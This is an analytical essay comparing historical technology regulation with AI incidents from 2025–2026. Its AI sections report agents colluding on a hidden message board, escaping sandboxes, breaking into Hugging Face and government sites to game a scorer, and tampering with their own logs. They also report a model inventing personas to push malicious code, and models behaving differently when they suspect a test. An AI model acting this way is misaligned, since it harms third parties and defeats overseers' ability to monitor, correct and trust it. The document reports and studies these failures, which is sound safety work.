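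Even then, some well-understood dangers went unfixed for a long time. Lesley Kennedy cites an official count of 32 midair collisions in the United States between 1938 and 1960 that involved at least one passenger plane and killed 456 people in total. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board in what was then the country's deadliest plane crash. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. Congress did not create a single agency to run air traffic control until after those collisions, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

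The authority to ground an aircraft helps only if regulators use it. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft within days. The delay was a serious failure, but it led to the loss of one more aircraft and did not put most of the world's passengers at risk.

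Rare disasters still make up most of the remaining risk in aviation. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, reports that fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. A falling number of accidents is weak evidence about total harm when one accident can outweigh all the others, and the worst case for AI could be far larger than for an airliner.

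### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s, General Motors and Standard Oil began selling petrol with a lead compound that made engines run more smoothly. William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned in 1922 that the compound might seriously threaten public health. In 1924, five workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations.

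New York City and several other places quickly banned the fuel after these deaths. In 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while the Surgeon General appointed a committee to study the fuel. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban as long as the industry followed safety rules. It also warned that heavier use might create dangers it hadn't been able to observe, and recommended further research at public expense.

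This was a sensible plan for later correction, but the government did not pay for the research. For about forty years, most of the evidence came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose work the lead industry funded. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans had roughly a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as their ancestors. The US government began phasing lead out of petrol in 1973, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were about to install. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

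The two responses differed even though the technology and the government were the same. The factory deaths were sudden, and everyone could see where the lead had come from. Drivers and children took in small amounts over many years, and they also got lead from paint, pipes and food cans, so nobody could prove that petrol had lowered a particular child's intelligence.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Lead levels in American children have fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, so correction worked for later generations.

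### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss, but by the end of the decade the United States and a few other countries had banned most CFC sprays.

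In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Atmospheric models had not predicted it, and scientists were still arguing about its cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first, the treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990, after the evidence had become much stronger, governments agreed to a full phase-out.

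Both sides of the AI dispute can cite the regulation of CFCs in their favor. Governments acted on a theory before they had proof, but they started with modest measures and tightened them as they learned more. They also had advantages that AI regulators may lack. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and these companies were able to develop substitutes.

Undoing the damage to the ozone layer is taking much longer than stopping it did. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and recovery over Antarctica will probably take another 79 years from the treaty.

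A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence about whether the correction is working. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). Unusual weather explains the increase, and the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached around the year 2000.

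The treaty also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would shrink. Instead, the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports an estimate that, at current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Scientists found the mistake because they had kept measuring for decades after governments thought they had solved the problem.

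### Recombinant DNA and nuclear power

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to give bacteria DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried the group most. Researchers generally complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they replaced the pause with safety rules that depended on how dangerous each experiment might be. Riskier work, for example, required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

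The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978. By then, researchers had more evidence about the risks, including an experiment in which bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA were far less dangerous to mice than the virus itself. The restrictions did not stop the field from advancing. Scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and US regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

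James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided that the fears were baseless. In hindsight, the alarm does seem to have been at least largely false, but the pause it prompted did little harm. The pause was short, covered only some experiments and gave scientists time to agree on rules. It was also easier to keep than a pause on AI would be, because relatively few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on NIH grants, and almost no industry stood to lose money.

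Excessive caution about nuclear power may have caused many deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, then at NASA, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Germany closed several reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned more coal as a result. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, the closures would take less than four years to cause as many deaths as the UN-backed estimate for Chernobyl. These figures rest on models of how pollution affects health, but even at half that rate, the closures would reach the Chernobyl estimate in less than eight years.

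The American case is less clear. Critics of precaution often blame fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for the end of new nuclear construction in the United States. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reply that the decline had started earlier. By late 1975, developers had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. This is a good objection to blaming one accident, but safety rules themselves affected what reactors cost. Hansen and Tickner also do not weigh, in their discussion of nuclear power, the deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead.

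### How often precaution was a mistake

Hansen and Tickner's chapter appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of the best-known collection of such histories. The first volume, from 2001, described 14 cases in which people received early warnings of a hazard and did too little. The second added others, including leaded petrol. The agency's editors chose the topics with advice from scientists, including members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that studies occupational and environmental health. They asked experts who had already worked on each hazard to write about it, and other experts reviewed the chapters.

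That is a reasonable way to find out why governments act late, and one lesson the agency drew from the first volume was to avoid "paralysis by analysis". But this approach can't show how often governments act late, because the editors were mostly looking for failures. They did invite industry representatives to submit cases of unnecessary precaution for the first volume, but received none they considered suitable.

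In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap by searching the literature and interviewing experts for alleged false alarms. They found 88, most of them in a handful of books and reports by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

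Only four of the 88 cases qualified. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and the evidence was still uncertain in about another third. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, and cases where removing one danger would have created another. For example, a ban on nitrites in bacon might have reduced cancer but caused more botulism. US regulators instead lowered the permitted amount and required an ingredient that blocks carcinogens from forming.

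The economist and risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised an earlier version of the review, which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argues that the reviewers called many highly uncertain risks "real" even though nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value, or a statistical association as a proven cause, and that such criteria could make nonexistent risks look real.

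Of the 88 cases, the review found about 29 real risks, about 29 uncertain ones and 4 false alarms. False alarms therefore made up roughly 12% of the settled cases. That share would fall to 6% if all the uncertain risks turned out to be real, and rise to 53% if they all turned out to be imaginary. The 88 cases are also a collection of complaints about regulation, not a sample of precautionary decisions. The review is good evidence that critics often wrongly call risks false alarms, but it doesn't establish how often precaution is a mistake.

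False alarms may also be harder to discover than missed warnings. The harm from a dangerous product eventually provides evidence of the danger, but after a government bans a safe product, people stop using it, and researchers have less reason and fewer opportunities to show that it was safe.

One of the four confirmed false alarms is directly relevant to the case for acting on agreed danger signs. In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a US Army base and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought, with some reason, that distribution would take too long, since in the 1957 pandemic health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began.

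The pandemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, so the government suspended the programme. Waiting for a trigger would have been better, but officials could not have known that. Even Hansen and Tickner, who count the programme as a false alarm, think the decision may have been reasonable given what scientists knew then.

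Some precautions are easier to correct than others. The US government ended its swine flu programme within a year, but regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which turned out to be safe for consumers, for about two decades.

### What made correction work

Correction was fastest when people could see the harm and trace it to its cause. Aircraft crashes are easy to see, and investigators can use wreckage and flight recorders to trace the cause. The deaths at the lead factory were also visible and traceable, but the damage to children in the streets was not. Whether a harm is visible can depend as much on science as on the harm itself. People couldn't see the loss of ozone, but scientists could measure it and identify the chemicals responsible.

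People had time to learn from earlier technologies when each failure did limited damage. An airliner carries a few hundred people, so even after repeated mistakes society could still investigate and try again, as Wildavsky's theory of trial and error requires. Leaded petrol and CFCs spread worldwide before anyone stopped them. Their damage built up slowly enough for people to respond eventually, but a fast harm on the same scale would have been much worse.

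The authority to stop an activity also mattered, but was seldom enough on its own. US health officials had a chance to act against leaded petrol in 1926, but they lacked good evidence and then did little to collect it. The aviation bureau had the power to investigate crashes, but some of the mistakes behind them were its own. The best results came when the people who looked for harm were independent of those who profited from or promoted the technology.

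Substitutes also made it easier to give up a technology. Governments could more easily demand an end to CFCs once companies had alternatives, and Hansen and Tickner note that the mistaken caution about food irradiation did consumers little harm because better hygiene could achieve much the same result. Hospitals and businesses could often replace a dangerous AI model with an older or weaker one, at least until they came to depend on abilities that only the dangerous model had.

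### Why these cases may mislead

Nobody would be around to write the history of a technology that had killed everyone. If earlier technologies had each carried a large risk of extinction, historians would still find only cases in which humanity survived. Even without this problem, a few survivals would prove little. Suppose each of five technologies had a chance p of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all five is

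(1 − p)^5

which is still about 5% when p is as high as 45%. With a hundred technologies, the same calculation would allow p to be no more than about 3%. And because survivors are the only people who can do this counting, their survival is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have chosen bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. A severe ozone hole could then have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. Nobody had chosen chlorine to protect the ozone layer, so the success of the Montreal Protocol owes a good deal to luck.

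The answer also depends much on which technology AI is compared with. People who compare it with aircraft will expect frequent small accidents and steady improvement, while those who compare it with leaded petrol will expect companies to play down the danger as the harm builds up. In the earlier example about warning times, people needed 42 months to notice a problem, agree on a response and fix it. Of the five cases here, only recombinant DNA clearly took less time than that from first warning to effective action, and it is the only one with no known harm to anyone. Ozone took 13 years and leaded petrol about 50.

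AI also has a combination of features that none of the five technologies had. An AI system that could copy itself would in this respect be more like an invasive species than an aircraft. In 1935, scientists in Queensland released cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging the sugar crop. The toads did little to control the beetles but multiplied and spread across northern Australia, and stopping the programme could not have removed them.

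The largest difference is that no earlier technology improved itself. Investigators could study one aircraft in roughly the time engineers took to design the next. International rules ask for a final accident report within a year if possible, and the airline association IATA already worries that late reports hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. At 2026's pace, a frontier lab might replace an AI model before a year-long investigation of it ended. If AI takes over more of the research, investigators will fall further behind unless they can also use AI to work faster.

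Earlier technologies also had no aims of their own, so they had no reason to hide their faults. The nearest precedent for a technology that does is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Regulators approved the cars, and researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess pollution in 2014 by measuring it on the road, more than five years after the first of these cars went on sale in the United States.

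## What AI incidents have shown so far

Most known AI failures were much easier to see than Volkswagen's software, which fooled regulators for years. They show how people noticed a problem, how long they took to correct it and whether the fix lasted. For AGI, it also matters how much harm the same failure would have done with a more capable system, although any answer is partly guesswork.

### A flattering chatbot

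On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, praised poor ideas and encouraged impulsive behaviour. Within days, users were posting examples online. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard tests looked good, though none of them measured flattery. One likely cause of the flattery was a training change that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval therefore probably contributed to the failure, whereas Zuckerberg expects customers to push companies towards alignment.

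The correction took less than a week because the harm was public and the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. But customers can resist a correction. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many complained that the company brought it back within days. People noticed the earlier flattery because it was clumsy. Subtler flattery from a more capable model might have passed for good advice and lasted longer.

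### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Most of the agents that caused trouble were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

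*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what these agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

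Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing. A few agents refused to take part. Many others noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

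| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw this and some of the messages |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to an internal service | |
| 4–7 July | Caused an outage of that service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and restarted the tests |
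| 8 July | Set up a new message board | |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI noticed, traced the attack to its own models and said so publicly |

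OpenAI's first repair failed within about a day of restarting the tests. The security team had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the people leading the response did not know that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. They treated the problem as an outage, although the underlying problem was what the agents were trying to do. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

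Hugging Face might have had some warning too. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI's agents had taken over user accounts there and were testing the site for weaknesses as early as May. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* also describes notes found in OpenAI's systems, apparently left by an agent for future versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions.

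Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from that September. Months before the incident, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. This account comes from two unnamed people, but it fits OpenAI's own description of the monitoring it lacked.

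The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. By the time Hugging Face locked out the rest, activity had fallen a long way, and OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

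### What OpenAI found when it looked back

OpenAI found more cases when it searched its records. By late September it had notified dozens of outside organisations about unwanted activity by its models and was still searching, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases were break-ins, and others were what the company calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's sites that the owners then have to clean up.

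Two of the break-ins were at Australian government agencies. In June, agents looking up answers to test questions got into non-public files on a health statistics site. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August and told officials on 10 September. In the second case, apparently also in June, a model collected unpublished fire statistics, and the government heard about it only on 1 October. OpenAI found no sign that anyone's medical records were involved. It later apologised for its slow response, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

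These delays happened partly because the agents did little harm. Hugging Face noticed a large attack within days, while the copying of some fire statistics went unnoticed for months. That is mildly reassuring, since bigger failures should tend to attract attention sooner. But it also means that small failures, which later correction relies on for early warning, are the easiest to miss.

After July, OpenAI went much further than it had in its first attempt at repairs. It paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at or above a certain capability can use tools. The company expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. This is a good conditional commitment on a small scale, because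 responders can stop a test without first winning an argument about schedules.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitors for the investigation with hindsight, and they may do worse on a failure nobody has seen before. An alert alone would not have been enough. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but no rule required anyone to act on them.

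### A test run by a government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system that was running a cybersecurity test, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

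In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

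If maintainers catch an attempt like this 90% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A more capable agent would write more convincing code and create more convincing personas, which would lower the rate at which maintainers catch it.

AISI corrected the problem far faster than OpenAI did, but the hour it took is measured from the alert, and the agents had begun acting this way three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off misuse filters to measure their full capabilities. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is a general difficulty for later correction, because a practice with a perfect record can become dangerous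 when it is applied to newer models.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when staff replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when staff asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the attacks were not simply a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction could fix.

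Anthropic has reported separate incidents from cybersecurity tests of its own models. It says that in these incidents a single copy of Claude acted alone, never tried to hide its actions and sometimes tried to stop the task. Behaviour therefore varies considerably between cases, even within one company's models. But OpenAI and AISI both found that very hard or impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. Labs can act on this finding, and OpenAI has started rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping.

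### The race to repair PHP

An incident in October 2026 tested a different kind of correction, in which developers had to fix flaws before attackers could use them. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that its developers released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models.

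A fix protects a website only once the site's owner installs it, and publishing the fix shows attackers where to look. News of the flaws had also leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than site owners, and some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

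The defenders seem to have won this race, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that defenders can use the same AI as attackers. But they had some advantages they may not have next time. The researchers who found the flaws reported them, and organisations like the BBC have staff who can respond the same day. A more capable model would help whoever used it first, and small websites that take weeks to install an update would be exposed in the meantime.

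### Do the fixes work?

The best evidence that labs can train this behaviour out of their models comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 it tested models in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, with some of the protections deliberately removed. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the figure was 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rate fell roughly thirteenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 within months, even though the newer model was more capable.

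Safeguards around a model can also help. OpenAI found that the rate at which its models would compromise computer infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had run without those protections.

People who favour later correction are right to cite these large improvements, but whether they are enough depends on how many agents are running. At a rate of 3.1%, a thousand agents in such scenarios would produce about 31 violations. The message board at Hugging Face's expense began with just one agent asking for help, and other agents found it within hours.

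Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a separate test by AISI, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and always behaves well in those. It could misbehave in three-quarters of the remaining 4% and its overall rate of misbehaviour would still be only 3%.

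The published figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can mention the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Testers could find out more by comparing its behaviour in scenarios where it voices suspicion with its behaviour in those where it doesn't, though they would need a lot of scenarios because the second kind is so rare. Until then, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that the models behave better in tests, but weaker evidence about how they behave elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

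### Two readings of the break-in

People who favour later correction can see the Hugging Face attack as a partial success, because the failure appeared while it was still small. Hugging Face locked the agents out, replaced its credentials and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes, even at weekends, when the main attack came. OpenAI then changed how it trains and tests its models.

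On this reading, the causes were also ordinary. One specialist quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* was worried that the safeguards around a very capable system were too weak, not that the AI had become malicious. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds that the main lessons, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code, are older than the incident, though the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

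The other reading is that the attack was a warning shot, and that greater capability would have made it a catastrophe. OpenAI itself calls it a warning shot. One of the three investigators goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

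The case for reading the incident as a warning shot is stronger when it comes to how the attack ended. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor its staff stopped the agents at Hugging Face, and the same swarm went on to take over part of OpenAI's own research network. At least 20% of the agents whose records investigators read had clearly considered tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained altered entries. The alterations were small experiments meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But a more capable swarm with the same interest in tampering might have left investigators with much less evidence.

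A more capable system would not necessarily do more damage. A better model might have realised that its task was impossible, or that the scorer made no check, and so had no reason to attack anyone. The swarm also did limited harm partly because its aims were so limited. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it found nothing there that would help. Greater capability makes such failures catastrophic only if models' aims and judgement don't improve with it, and the sandbox figures suggest that labs can improve them, at least as far as tests can measure.

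Both readings are partly right. The agents wrote their plans in plain words and left tens of thousands of messages, starting two months before the main attack, so dangerous behaviour can be visible before it is too late. But visible failures led to an effective response only after another company had been harmed. A warning has to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to act. The people who saw the signs in May lacked that authority, and the executives who received emails had it but also had a release date to meet. The public disclosure in July finally led to an effective response, and executives and governments soon took up the case as well.

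### Why the record can't settle the worst case

As with earlier technologies, surviving many incidents puts only a loose limit on how bad the next one could be. Even after 300 independent incidents without a catastrophe, each new incident could plausibly still have as much as a 1% chance of causing one. If such incidents became daily, a 1% chance would mean a catastrophe about every 100 days on average.

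Even this limit is too generous, because nearly all recorded incidents, like the quiet years in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, involve systems too weak to cause a global catastrophe. The lessons that do carry over to stronger systems are about how AI systems behave, such as whether they break rules when stuck, and how well people respond.

The record is also incomplete, and nobody knows by how much. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second, and investigators could estimate the number of incidents in a similar way. If one search of a lab's records finds 40 incidents, an independent search finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two searches found 50 between them, so about ten are probably still missing. The method fails for incidents that are hard for either search to find,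 such as those caused by a system that hides its behaviour well.

More searching turns up more incidents, so the many disclosures in autumn 2026 do not by themselves show that models were becoming more dangerous. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out voluntary rules for disclosing such cases and was released with six new reports. A company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't search for them, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

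Even the best investigation so far had gaps. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the most important question for assessing the worst case. METR wants future investigations to cover this and to trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

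Researchers can study that question without waiting for a worse incident by replaying an old one with higher stakes and a newer model. AISI partly did this with its own incident. In those replays, the newer Claude models attacked less often, and their outputs more often stated that they were being tested.

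## What technology leaders have said, 2014 to 2026

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. Technology executives had been arguing since 2014 about whether it was safe to wait for one. The table lists their main public statements up to 2023. Few of the statements included a probability or a date, which makes them hard to check.

| Date and setting | Speaker | Size of the risk | When to act | Who should act |
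|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014, talk at MIT | Elon Musk | Probably the biggest threat to human existence | Before harm | National and perhaps international regulators |
| January 2015, online question session | Bill Gates | A serious concern, decades away | Not stated | Not stated |
| March 2015, Nvidia conference | Andrew Ng | Too remote to work on | Not yet | Nobody yet |
| July 2017, meeting of US governors | Musk | A threat to civilisation as a whole | Before harm | Government |
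| July 2017, Facebook broadcast | Mark Zuckerberg | Doomsday talk is irresponsible | While building AI | Developers |
| March 2023, open letter | Musk and many others | Possible loss of control of civilisation | At once, for at least six months | Labs, or governments if labs refuse |
| May 2023, Senate hearing | Sam Altman | Significant harm to the world | Now | A new licensing agency |
| May 2023, one-sentence statement | Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Gates and others | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
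| June 2023, essay | Marc Andreessen | AI will not decide to kill people | After misuse | Courts and police, under existing law |

### The first warnings

In a 2015 blog post, before he ran an AI company, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. That May he told Musk, in an email later disclosed in court, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should get there first. The two men helped to found OpenAI that December. Leaders of later labs have defended their companies in much the same way. They may be right, but each new lab also speeds up the race that its founders give as their reason for joining.

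Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future but thought it was too early to worry about them. The comparison holds only if people would see the danger coming for a long time, as they would see settlers filling up Mars. Bill Gates was worried, but he expected machines to take over many jobs first and to become dangerous a few decades later.

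Musk's speech to the governors on 15 July 2017 is the clearest early statement of the case for precaution. He said that usually bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years the government sets up a regulatory agency. He thought this had been tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs because they harmed some people but not society as a whole. With AI, he said, "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late". He asked the government to learn about the technology first and write rules afterwards.

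Zuckerberg answered eight days later. He agreed that people should be careful about how they build technology, but said calls to slow AI down were "really questionable" because AI would make cars safer and help doctors diagnose disease. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

Zuckerberg and Musk were partly talking about different things. Zuckerberg meant the next five to ten years, while Musk meant a superhuman system that might arrive at any time. Nine years later, Zuckerberg's forecast has held up fairly well, since AI has brought real benefits and no global catastrophe. Musk gave no date, so his forecast can't have failed yet. That is a weakness in a warning, because people can't learn much from the fact that it hasn't come true.

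### The arguments of 2023

Musk signed the open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. Altman did not sign and said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify what should be done, by whom or by when, which is probably why people who disagreed about the pause could sign it together. Thinking that AI might cause extinction evidently did not commit anyone to precaution. Gates also signed, and in July he wrote that people had responded to the first car crashes with speed limits and licensing rather than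 a ban, and that they could manage AI's risks in a similar way.

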